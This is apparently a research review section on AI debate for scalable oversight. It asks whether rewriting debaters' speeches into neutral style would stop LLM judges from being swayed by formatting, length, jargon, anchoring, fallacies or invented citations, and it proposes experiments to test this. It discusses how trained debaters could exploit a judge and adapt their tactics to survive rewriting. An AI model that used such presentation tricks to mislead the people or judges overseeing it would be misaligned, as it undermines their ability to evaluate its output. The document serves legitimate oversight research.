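A debate rewriter should let a text influence the judge only through its content, whereas a jailbreak defence rewrites text to stop it from influencing a model. The closest tests of this kind of rewriting come from using language models as graders. Developers have a model compare two answers or score a single answer, then use the results to rank other models or as the reward in training. If presentation sways the grader, a developer can apply neutral rewriting to each answer before grading, or leave the answers unchanged and correct the grader.

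### Format preference in model judges

To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content. One version used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. Five model judges compared the versions, seeing each pair in both orders, and could pick either one or declare a tie. A tie is the right verdict when the content is the same, so any preference counts as bias. Each judge's score is

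*b* = *P*(picks the formatted version) − *P*(picks the plain version)

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. For a judge that never declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picks the formatted version 88% of the time and the plain one 12%.

Soumik also showed 30 of the pairs to two people, one of them Soumik, who chose the version they would rather read and use.

| Judge | Format score, all pairs | Picked formatted, 30 pairs | Picked plain, 30 pairs |
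|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | not tested | 57% | 43% |

The human choices are equivalent to a score of 0.14, close to GPT-4o's and far below those of the other four judges. The sample was small, with two people and 30 pairs, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Still, both people picked the plain version at least 37% of the time, and none of those four judges picked it more than 17% of the time.

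Formatting swayed these judges more than the other features Soumik measured. Preference for the first answer never exceeded 0.04. Preference for the longer answer ranged from −0.12 for Claude, which favoured shorter ones, to 0.44 for Llama.

Some of the format preference may be reasonable. Soumik points out that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to follow. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked the formatted version every time, but on creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only 20 comparisons, and newer models have since replaced all five judges.

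Formatting matters much less when one answer is clearly wrong than when the answers differ only in format, which is the case a format score measures. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, researchers gave wrong solutions to school mathematics problems neat equations and step headings, and put the correct solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 91.2%.

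In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. They had a model add attractive formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Across 18 judges, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 12.2% to 61.9%.

The three studies used different judges and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that formatting determines more verdicts when the answers differ less in content. A debate between two well-trained copies of one model would often be close.

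### Restyling answers that a judge had misgraded

If presentation causes grading errors, restyling the answers should fix them. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 224 solutions to math exam problems by high-school students. Experts had marked the solutions with a step-by-step scoring guide. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the experts' by at least two points on 28.7% of the solutions, while a second human marker never differed by that much on a sample of 50. Gemini made such errors on only 12.8% of the solutions that language models had written to the same problems.

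One possible explanation is that students write less tidily than models, and that this confuses the judge. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and had a model rewrite them in a textbook style, with numbered steps, standard notation and formal wording. The instructions were close to those a debate rewriter would need. The model had to keep every step, shortcut and mistake, and it never saw the exam problem, which made it harder to correct the student by accident.

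After the rewrite, the judge was still at least two points off on 64 of the 72 solutions (88.9%), and exactly right on two.

Even the eight improvements may overstate what restyling did. These solutions were in the test because the judge had misgraded them, and a judge whose marks vary a little from run to run would grade some of them nearly right on a second try without any rewriting. Regrading the unchanged solutions would show how many. The test also left out every solution the judge had graded accurately, so it can't show whether restyling would have made any of those marks less accurate.

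The judge's errors help explain the result. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of the large errors by cause. In 41%, the judge was too generous after a calculation mistake, and in 31% it was too lenient about a gap in the logic. The remaining 28% involved skipped steps or unusual layout, and a faithful rewriter could change only the layout. In one solution, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general case, then left a term out of a sum. The judge's comments identified both faults, but it gave 10 points out of 14 where the expert had given 5. Rewriting the solution in better notation would not have removed the faults or made the judge stricter.

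The target style may also have hurt the results. Numbered steps and typeset equations are the kind of polish that most of Soumik's judges preferred, and extra polish could make a lenient judge more lenient. A plainer target might have done better, but probably not by much, given the causes of the errors.

Mao and colleagues also checked whether restyling made the students' reasoning more predictable to a language model. For each step, they recorded the highest probability that a small language model gave to any word, or piece of a word, in the next step. The average was 0.33 for mistaken steps by language models and 0.11 for mistaken steps by students. Restyling the student steps made them less predictable, lowering their average to 0.06.

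Restyling has helped when style itself caused a bad decision, as it did for one of the models that handled Priest's consumer complaints. Priest had first shown that the decisions depended on how people wrote. In the exam test, untidy writing was only one of several possible causes of bad decisions. A developer who plans to restyle debate speeches should first measure how many of the judge's errors depend on style, because restyling can't fix the others.

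### Rewording steps in an agent's log

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested rewording on a different kind of judgement. When an AI agent fails a task, which may take dozens of steps, developers want to know which step went wrong. Benchmarks for this plant an error in one step and score a model judge on whether it finds that step. A good judge compares the step with the rest of the log, but Xu and Gao wanted to know whether a simpler method could score as well.

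A classifier was trained on 311 logs, each 30 steps long, from an agent that plays a text game. It reads the agent's written reasoning one step at a time, as a list of word frequencies that gives less weight to words found in most steps. It doesn't see the task, the word order or any other step. It scores each step and picks the one with the highest score.

The classifier found the planted error in all 311 logs from tasks outside its training set, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8%. Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 98.4%, so it did not depend on a few giveaway phrases. It gave its largest weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

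Xu and Gao then had another model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 of the logs. That model saw neither the rest of the log nor any sign that the step was faulty. People compared 60 paraphrases with their originals and judged 56 equivalent and 4 slightly different. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The classifier still found 273 of the 285 errors, or 95.8%.

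The two judges were as accurate after paraphrasing as before, which is evidence that a careful paraphrase can leave a judge's performance intact. This doesn't show that paraphrasing helps. The judges seem not to have relied on the exact wording, so there was little for paraphrasing to fix.

The classifier's result is harder to interpret. The planted errors may be visible in the text of a single step, for instance when the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. In that case, the classifier was detecting content, which the paraphrase should preserve. Alternatively, planting an error may leave a trace in the wording, which would be a leak. Xu and Gao say that their tests don't separate these two explanations. The classifier was also a fixed probe, so a retrained one might recover more than 95.8%.

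The same study shows a risk of training a judge. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the correct answers for these logs, and the models then found at least 99.7% of the errors. They had learned that the agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the planted error, an accident of how the benchmark's makers built the logs. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the share of errors the trained judges found fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4. Rewording the faulty step didn't lower the trained judges' scores in the two cases tested. The judges relied on which parts of the log contained text, and rewording one passage at a time doesn't change that.

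### When a rewrite changes which answer is better

Restyling two answers could also change which one deserves to win. To build their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues told a model to rewrite each pair of answers so that one superficial feature, such as length, formatting or confidence, shifted from the better answer to the worse one, and to change as little else as possible. Because a rewrite might still alter the meaning or reverse the ranking, they then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the rewritten answers, and kept a pair only if Gemini's verdict matched the original human choice.

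There were initially 500 pairs for each of seven superficial features. The filter kept 2,380 of the 3,500 pairs, removing about a third. It kept the fewest for length (291) and the most for emotional tone (397).

The filter removes one pair in three, but damage from rewriting is not the only reason it removes pairs. The checking model may disagree with the people who ranked the original answers. On three unfiltered sets of pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human choice on only 74% to 80% of the originals, so a strong judge would reject at least a fifth of the pairs even without rewriting. The added style may also sway the checking model, in which case the filter removes a pair because of style bias rather than damage.

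For two other features, gender and race, the benchmark only added a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman", to the start of the better answer. The filter still removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. Most of the losses among the restyled pairs could therefore have the same causes, and the true share of rewrites that changed the ranking might be small. The benchmark doesn't provide a way to estimate that share.

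The filter probably also makes the judges look more robust than they are. If it removed the pairs in which style swayed a strong model, the remaining pairs are easier, and the formatting figures of 12.2% to 61.9% are likely too low.

A debate developer who wanted to check restatements would have the same difficulty. Testing whether the better side is still better after rewriting takes a judge who is immune to presentation, and a developer with such a judge wouldn't need a rewriter. Checks on specific facts, numbers and qualifiers avoid this problem because they compare a speech only with its own restatement.

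### Correcting the judge instead

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares two ways of leaving the answers alone and changing how the judge works. The first is a warning, in which the judge's instructions describe a particular bias before it reads the answers. The second is a recheck:

1. The judge gives its verdict as usual.
2. The same model analyses whether the named bias influenced the verdict.
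3. It decides again in light of that analysis.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 on seven biases, mostly with 500 pairs of answers for each. The table gives the three judges' average accuracy for the four biases closest to presentation. In the last three rows, only the wrong answer had the feature.

| Feature | No correction | Warning | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
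| Polished formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Confident wording | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Invented citations and institutions | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |

The warning about formatting slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy, while the recheck raised it. Gemma 4 gained the most from the recheck, going from 91.2% to 95.6%. The recheck also did far better than the warning on length, again mainly because of Gemma 4.

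For invented authority, the warning worked better than the recheck, the reverse of the earlier result. Without correction, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 pairs. The warning fixed 62 of these errors and the recheck only 28. In a typical failed recheck, the model recognised that the citation was made up and the claim false. But it considered whether its verdict was biased instead of which answer was right, and concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question.

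Both methods work best when someone has already named the bias. When Claude was asked to recheck only for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on invented authority was 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when it was told the specific problem and 78.8% with no correction. On formatting, the general question gave no improvement. A debater in training could find a persuasive device that nobody has named.

The test design also favours both methods, because the wrong answer always had the citations or the confident tone. A judge that always picked the plainer or more hesitant answer would have scored 100%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a new bias against citations and confidence. In a real debate, the honest side will often be confident and cite genuine sources, and a judge with this bias would penalise it. Repeating the tests with the citations or confident tone on the correct answer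 half the time would show how much of the gain is real.

Other corrections to the judge have had mixed results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered Soumik's format score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining that reasoning with a scoring guide and grading each pair in both orders lowered Gemini's score only to 0.74 and raised Claude's to 0.73. For the exam solutions, telling the judge to verify each step before grading increased the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

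The choice of judge seems to matter at least as much as the instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all the features in their benchmark, bias overturned 10% to 12% of the correct verdicts of three reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) and 42% of those of Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for grading. They also trained judges on examples in which style and quality conflicted, and report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability. But training can also backfire, as it did with the agent logs.

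### What each remedy can reach

The case for rewriting is strongest for formatting. Removing headings, bold text and bullet points requires little judgement about the claims, and an ordinary program could do much of it without the risk of a model changing a number. A warning did not help with formatting, and the recheck helped but takes extra computation for every verdict.

Translating both sides into one language is another change that doesn't rely on the judge to watch for bias, though debaters would normally share a language anyway. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that most model judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages, and that the judges' greater familiarity with English text explained only part of this preference.

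Rewriting works less well on confident wording, because a faithful restatement has to keep the stated certainty, and with it some of the effect on the judge. Warning the judge to discount the tone leaves the claim unchanged. It raised accuracy by 3.6 points for two of the judges, while Claude's stayed at 99.0%.

Rewriting can do even less about an invented citation, because a faithful rewriter has to keep it. The warning was the best of the tested remedies, but it makes the judge suspicious of citations without identifying the false ones. Looking up the study would show whether the citation is real, and an opponent in a debate has a reason to check.

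Rewriting can remove a persuasive device that nobody has identified, whereas a warning to the judge covers only what its author thought of. For example, an odd phrase that happens to sway the judge may disappear in a paraphrase, as the meaningless strings in jailbreak prompts did. A recheck might catch some of these devices, but the results for the general question about bias are not encouraging. However, rewriting can also delete a qualifier or merge two premises. Correcting the judge avoids this and lets it quote exactly what each side wrote.

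Neither remedy fixes errors that come from the judge's own limits. Gemini 3 Pro still made large grading errors on about a quarter or more of the student exam solutions, whether it was given restyled solutions, new instructions or worked examples of correct grading. If a debate judge knows that a step is missing and still gives the answer most of the marks, the other side has to explain why the step matters.

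The two approaches can be combined, with a program stripping the formatting from both speeches and the judge then rechecking its verdict on the unaltered wording. To test whether a model rewriter adds anything to that, an experimenter would have the same judge grade three versions of the same pairs (as written, stripped of formatting, and fully restated), each with and without a recheck. The feature being tested would have to appear equally often on the correct and wrong sides. The judge would also have to grade the untouched pairs twice, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an improvement.

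## What the results predict for debate transcripts

No published experiment seems to have rewritten debate speeches in a neutral style and then measured whether the judge's verdicts improved. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured how much rhetorical tactics sway people who read a whole debate. The tactics they studied are the ones a rewriter would have to remove, and the size of the effect indicates how much removing them could improve verdicts.

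### Four tactics in detective-story debates

Liu and colleagues took four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. Each side retold the case, made its accusation and then replied to the other.

In the manipulated debates, one side's accusation and reply used one of four tactics, while every other speech stayed the same. Each story had 16 manipulated debates (four tactics, two sides and two versions of each) and one without any tactic, for 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided which suspect was guilty.

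The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for each tactic were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant alone, because only about 75 people saw each tactic.

Readers chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a tactic and 49.7% when the second speaker did, and the 8.6 points are half of that gap. In the debates without a tactic, they chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time, more often than when the first speaker used one. Only 72 people read those debates, so the 70.8% could easily be ten points off. The study still shows that moving a tactic from one side to the other changes verdicts, but it gives weaker evidence that adding a tactic to either side gains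 that side 8.6 points.

The figure is probably also higher than a random set of tactics would produce. Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side using the tactic and none moved away.

### What a plain restatement would remove

Liu and colleagues separated content from style differently than a debate judge needs to. Their style plan controlled both the wording and how the facts were linked to the conclusion. A neutral rewriter should keep that link because it is reasoning.

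| Tactic | Estimated effect | What a plain restatement could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 7.2 points | Most of the technical wording | Any real distinction in a technical term |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | Surplus words | The added reason and its facts |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | Phrases that label one point as central | The order and the return to the first point |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | Loaded words | The faulty inference |

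Rewriting works best on jargon. One of the models for this tactic calls a witness's mistake about a time a "localized temporal inconsistency" with "limited probative value". A rewriter could turn this into "The witness got one time wrong, which matters little." This keeps the claim but removes the technical language that made it sound authoritative. Some influence might survive because the sentence still asserts that the mistake matters little, but the opponent can dispute that.

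**Verbosity** added a supporting reason as well as extra words. A rewriter that shortened the speech but kept its content would keep that reason, and a reader who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily mistaken.

In one debate about a stolen necklace, the thief, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels that marked the bedroom carpet, and the innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One reader sided against the colonel because his pockets seemed to be better evidence of opportunity than the carpet marks. His accuser was using the verbosity tactic, and the researchers had prepared two reasons against the colonel, one of which was the pockets. If the pockets were the added reason, a faithful rewriter would have kept them.

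**Anchoring** meant making one fact the reference point at the start of the accusation and returning to it in the reply. A rewriter could delete phrases such as "the central reason" and some of the repetition, but if it keeps the original order, the anchor still comes first. Moving the anchor risks breaking the reasoning, and to decide where it belongs, the rewriter has to judge how important the fact is.

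**Fallacies** would mostly survive rewriting. Suppose a debater argues that one angry outburst at a coworker shows exactly who the defendant is. The plain version, "The defendant lost his temper once, which shows his character," makes the same hasty generalisation. To remove it, the rewriter would have to decide that the inference is bad, which is the judge's job. To remove a straw man, which is a distorted version of the opponent's claim, the rewriter would also have to check it against the opponent's speech.

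Rewriting would probably weaken one fallacy, begging the question, by accident. Suppose a speaker calls an explanation "dishonest" and then treats its dishonesty as proof of an intention to mislead. A rewriter that removes loaded words might delete "dishonest" and with it the speaker's only premise. The argument would then look as weak as it was, but only because the rewriter had changed its content.

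Plain wording may also make a fallacy easier to notice, since there is less around it to distract the reader. Nobody has tested this in debates.

As a rough guess, rewriting removes 80% of the effect of jargon, a quarter of the effects of verbosity and anchoring, and none of the effect of fallacies. If so, it would remove about 31% of the combined effect, or 2.7 of the 8.6 points. Removing much more than a third would require a rewriter that reorders points, discards reasons or corrects logic.

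### Why readers need some protection

Liu and colleagues also give a reason to want the rewriter, since their readers were bad at spotting the tactics. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55.2% reported bias, compared with 48.6% of those who read a debate with no tactic. Only 30% of readers of manipulated debates correctly named the side using a tactic.

Readers who did name the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a tactic may protect people, or people who disbelieved a side may have been readier to call it biased, since they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict. Readers who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate followed it just as often as those who did not. A warning that describes the tactics may therefore help people less than the warnings helped model judges.

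Rewriting would also leave any effect of speaking order in place. Readers were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. Liu and colleagues read this as a preference for the first speaker, but each story had one fixed speaking order, so the two stories with the true side first may have been easier. In debates on moral and other subjective questions, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that a model judge favoured the second speaker if that speaker could answer the first within the same round. Having both sides write at the same time and judging each debate in both orders deals with order effects, and takes less work than using a rewriter.

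### Evidence that persuasive debaters help the judge

A rewriter is useful only if the presentation it removes misleads the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Two models argued over a question about a long story that only they had read. Accuracy was 48% without the debates and 76% with them for model judges, and 60% and 88% for human judges.

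The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote several versions of an argument and submitted the one that a judging model rated most convincing. This selection used no information about which answer was correct, yet it made the judges more accurate. The added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one.

Some of that gain could come from delivery. A skilled debater points out the decisive quotation, says why it matters and puts it where the judge will see it. A neutral restatement that gives every sentence equal weight would remove this help.

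The experiment doesn't separate delivery from content, though, because the selected argument could have better wording, better quotations or both. When the researchers checked debates that human judges had got wrong, about two-thirds of the errors came from the correct debater's poor choice of quotations. That suggests the choice of evidence decided many of the verdicts, and a faithful rewriter would keep the same quotations.

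The benefit also depended on having an opponent. In consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, more persuasive AIs made the judge less accurate. An opponent can rebut a misleading quotation but may not be able to counter a confident tone. So in debate, persuasive content may help the judge, while persuasive delivery may help whichever side has it.

In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded which position each of four models held on 145 subjective questions, then had the models argue for and against it. The models won more often with positions they held. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own position as better, especially on clarity and relevance. Something other than polish therefore gave the sincere side its advantage. A rewriter would preserve that advantage if it came from the substance, but if it came from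 some feature of the wording, a rewriter could remove a signal that favours honest debaters.

Khan and colleagues also controlled some presentation without rewriting anything. Their model judges favoured longer arguments, so they imposed strict word limits and discarded arguments that broke them. A word limit applies equally to both debaters and never changes a number in an argument. It would have dealt with part of the verbosity tactic, and it makes the debater, who knows the case, choose what to cut.

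### Where weak judges go wrong

Two studies from 2026 trace many errors by model judges to causes that have little to do with style. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct.

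Debate raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score was an F1 averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge checked claims far less often once a critic had joined, and instead summarised the disagreement as if the claims were testimony. These two conditions fit the data, but with only five pairings they remain a hypothesis.

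A rewriter would not make a judge check anything. It might make judges less likely to check, since a restatement full of phrases such as "the debater states that" resembles testimony. The useful parts of the critics' speeches were concrete, such as an input that makes a program fail or an example grid that a proposed rule gets wrong. A rewriter has to reproduce these exactly, and there is little in them to neutralise.

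The other cause is the judge's starting belief. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general view of a topic before it judged debates about details. After the debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, so the debate mostly strengthened the starting view. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false view improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Restating the speeches would leave these beliefs in place, much as restyling exam solutions left most of a model judge's grading errors in place.

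Debate can help people with strong views judge claims more accurately. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical opinions about COVID-19 and had them question two AI debaters about whether a claim was true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. When judges instead talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

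### A model of gains and losses

A small model shows how removed presentation and lost content trade off against each other. It is an illustration, and its inputs come from studies with different judges and topics. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a correct verdict divided by the probability of a wrong one:

log-odds of a correct verdict = (1 − *d*)*a* ± (1 − *r*)*b*

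Here *a* measures how strongly the content of the two cases points to the right answer, and *b* is the advantage of the better-presented side. The sign is plus when the true side is better presented and minus when the false side is. The rewriter removes a share *r* of the presentation and loses a share *d* of the content's weight.

Setting *a* to 0.85 corresponds to 70% accuracy, about the level in Rahman and colleagues' debates. The detective debates can't be used to set *a* because their content barely pointed to the truth, and readers were right only about 52% of the time. Liu and colleagues did estimate *b* from those debates, at 0.366, rounded here to 0.35. A *b* of 0.35 moves a judge who would otherwise be evenly split by about 8.7 points, and one who is right 70% of the time by a little over 7 points.

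The table gives the predicted accuracy for several rewriters. The average assumes that each side is better presented in half of the debates.

| Rewriter | True side better presented | False side better presented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 62.2% | 69.5% |
| Removes all presentation, loses nothing | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Removes all presentation, loses 3% of content | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
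| Removes all presentation, loses 10% of content | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Removes 30% of presentation, loses nothing | 74.9% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| Removes 30% of presentation, loses 5% of content | 74.1% | 63.7% | 68.9% |

A perfect rewriter raises accuracy from 62% to 70% in debates where the false side is better presented, which are the cases people worry about. But it lowers accuracy by nearly as much where the true side is better presented, so average accuracy rises by only about half a point. Losing about 3% of the weight of the content cancels that gain.

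If rewriting removes 30% of the presentation, which is a more realistic guess, the average gain is about a quarter of a point, and losing 1.5% of the content cancels it. The share of content lost, *d*, is hard to estimate from the rewriting studies because a missing number may be irrelevant to a debate or may decide it. But model rewrites of scientific abstracts often lost some of the numbers, and a checker found material changes in up to 11.7% of restated consumer complaints, so a loss of 1.5% would be a good result.

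The model may still understate the damage because it applies the same percentage loss to both cases. Suppose the true side's case has a weight of 2.00 and the false side's has 1.15, a difference of 0.85. If the rewriter removes 10% from both, the difference falls to 0.765 and accuracy to 68.2%. If it removes 10% from the true side only, the difference falls to 0.65 and accuracy to 65.7%. In a close debate, even a small omission from one side is large relative to the difference between the cases.

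Summaries of parliamentary debates show how one-sided a restatement can be. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) maps which arguments support or attack each policy proposal and calculates the proposal's strength from that map. In one European Parliament debate, a provision had a strength of 0.47, meaning slightly more opposition than support. Its strength rose to 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and to 0.89 in Claude Haiku's, as if nearly everyone had approved. This provision was chosen because its strength varied the most, and a summary cuts far more than a restatement should. Still, a judge who read only the Haiku summary would have the wrong idea of who won the argument.

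Some of the model's simplifications favour the rewriter's critics instead. The model holds *a* fixed, but a judge might follow the argument better in plain speeches, which would make *d* negative. The model also has no term for the judge's own beliefs. A misinformed judge who is right 13% of the time has log-odds of about −1.9, which is more than five times the size of the presentation effect. For such a judge, neither the tactics nor their removal would change many verdicts.

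### Why the case rests on training

Neutral rewriting therefore offers little on a fixed set of debates and could easily do harm. The stronger case for it is that it could affect what debaters learn, because the verdict is also their reward.

In the model, a debater who defends the wrong answer wins 29.9% of the time when neither side has an edge in presentation, and 37.8% of the time when that debater has the edge. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the edge adds 0.16 to the debater's average reward per debate. A rewriter that removes 30% of the presentation cuts this to 0.11, and a perfect one cuts it to zero. Over thousands of debates, rewards of this size affect what debaters learn, even if the judge's average accuracy hardly changes while the rewriter is new.

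The rewriter also reduces the reward for good evidence, because it loses some content. Training responds to the reward for presentation relative to content, which the rewriter multiplies by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *d*), where *r* is the share of presentation it removes and *d* is the share of content it loses. With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.05, the factor is 0.74, so the relative reward for presentation falls by about a quarter. If *r* and *d* are equal, the relative reward doesn't change.

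Training could also change the two numbers that make the average gain so small. Debaters might become much better at presentation than a model that is only prompted, which would raise *b*. The better presentation might also end up more often on the false side, which has more to hide. The table shows how much content a rewriter that removes all of the presentation could lose before it does more harm than good.

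| Share of debates in which the false side is better presented | *b* = 0.35 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3% | 20% |
| 60% | 11% | 41% |
| All | 41% | Any loss is acceptable |

In the table's last cell, the false side's presentation is so strong that the judge is right only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Rewriting can also hurt. At *b* = 0.35, even a perfect rewriter lowers accuracy if the true side is better presented in more than about 53% of debates. The true side may well have that advantage before any training, because models argue more persuasively for what they believe.

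Whether to rewrite debate transcripts depends on how trained debaters behave, and there is little evidence about this. Khan and colleagues' debaters only chose among several drafts, which is much weaker pressure than long training. Their result suggests that mild pressure rewards substance at least as much as salesmanship. The few studies with real training have reached different conclusions about whether debaters learn to exploit the judge.

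Trained debaters would also adapt to the rewriter. They would drop jargon, which would no longer help them, and use tactics that survive rewriting, as fluent jailbreak prompts survived paraphrasing better than meaningless strings did. In the detective debates, adding another reason had the largest estimated effect of any tactic, and it would mostly survive. *r* would therefore fall during training, and a measurement on untrained debaters would overestimate it.

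Such a shift might be acceptable, because an opponent can rebut a weak extra reason or name a fallacy but can do little about a tone of authority except imitate it. If rewriting pushes the contest toward things the other side can attack, it helps even when the tactics remain. But this holds only if the judge takes rebuttals seriously. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique produced most of the gain. They did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

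### An experiment to measure *r* and *d*

Someone could measure both quantities in debates directly. The four detective stories would be a poor place to measure *d*, because the readers were right only about half the time. With *a* close to zero, there is no content effect for the rewriter to reduce. Questions that readers get right about 70% of the time, such as the COVID-19 claims, would work better. The experiment could run as follows:

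1. For each question, write one content plan per side that fixes the claims, evidence, reasoning and certainty.
2. Have a model write every speech twice from its plan, once plainly and once with a persuasive manner. Pair the speeches so that the true side has the persuasive manner in a third of the debates, the false side in a third and neither in the rest.
3. Restate all the speeches with the rewriter. Also make a version that a simple program has stripped of formatting and cut to a word limit, to see whether the model rewriter adds anything.
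4. Give each human judge one debate in one version. Let model judges read every version in both speaking orders, and have them judge the original twice to measure how much their verdicts vary anyway.
5. Estimate *a* and *b* separately for the original debates and the restated ones.

The third group in step 2 is there to test whether a persuasive manner helps both sides equally, which the detective debates left unclear. If the subscript 1 marks the originals and 2 the restatements, the two shares are

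*r* = 1 − *b*₂/*b*₁ and *d* = 1 − *a*₂/*a*₁

A value of *d* below zero would mean that the restatements helped the judge to see which case was stronger.

These estimates need many judgements. Liu and colleagues' estimate of *b* had a standard error of about 0.12, from 297 judgements of manipulated debates. At that precision, an 80% chance of detecting that a rewriter removed all of the effect would require about 500 judgements of manipulated originals and 500 of their restatements. Detecting a 30% removal would require about 5,700 of each, or roughly $51,000 at the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid per reader, before counting the debates with no tactic. The true requirement is higher because many readers would judge the same debates.

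Small losses of content are even harder to detect from verdicts. If each judgement is independent, detecting a *d* of 10% takes about 10,000 judgements of each version, and detecting 3% takes about 115,000. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from humans and just over 75,000 from models. Having the same model judge both versions of a debate would reduce the number needed, but considerable noise would remain. When Xu and Gao compared a judge's answers on 285 agent logs before and after a paraphrase, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from −2.2 to +4.9 points, too wide to detect an average gain of half a point.

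It is therefore better to check content directly as well. Since the experimenters wrote the content plans, they have a list of what each speech claims and can count the claims, numbers and qualifiers that are missing or different in the restatement. They should also delete one decisive fact on purpose in some debates and measure how much the verdicts change, because a count of claims can't show how much a single lost fact matters. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 readers who relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. A rewriter could preserve every other sentence and still ruin that debate by treating the shoe evidence as descriptive detail.

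An easier first test for presentation is to check whether a retrained probe can identify which restated speeches were originally persuasive. If the probe does no better than chance, the rewriter has probably removed the presentation a judge could use. If it does better, it may be detecting something harmless, such as the order of the points or the level of detail, and we would need the verdicts to find out whether that affects the judge.

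These measurements are all of untrained debaters. The decisive stage would train two sets of debaters from the same starting model, one with the rewriter between them and the judge and one without. At intervals, the experimenters would measure *r* and *d* again on new speeches, and people with full access to the evidence would rate the accuracy of the arguments. The experimenters would also record how often the judge checks a claim, since a trained debater can exploit a judge who doesn't. Rewriting would be worthwhile if the debaters trained with it made more accurate arguments, even if the judge's average accuracy in the first round of training had not changed.
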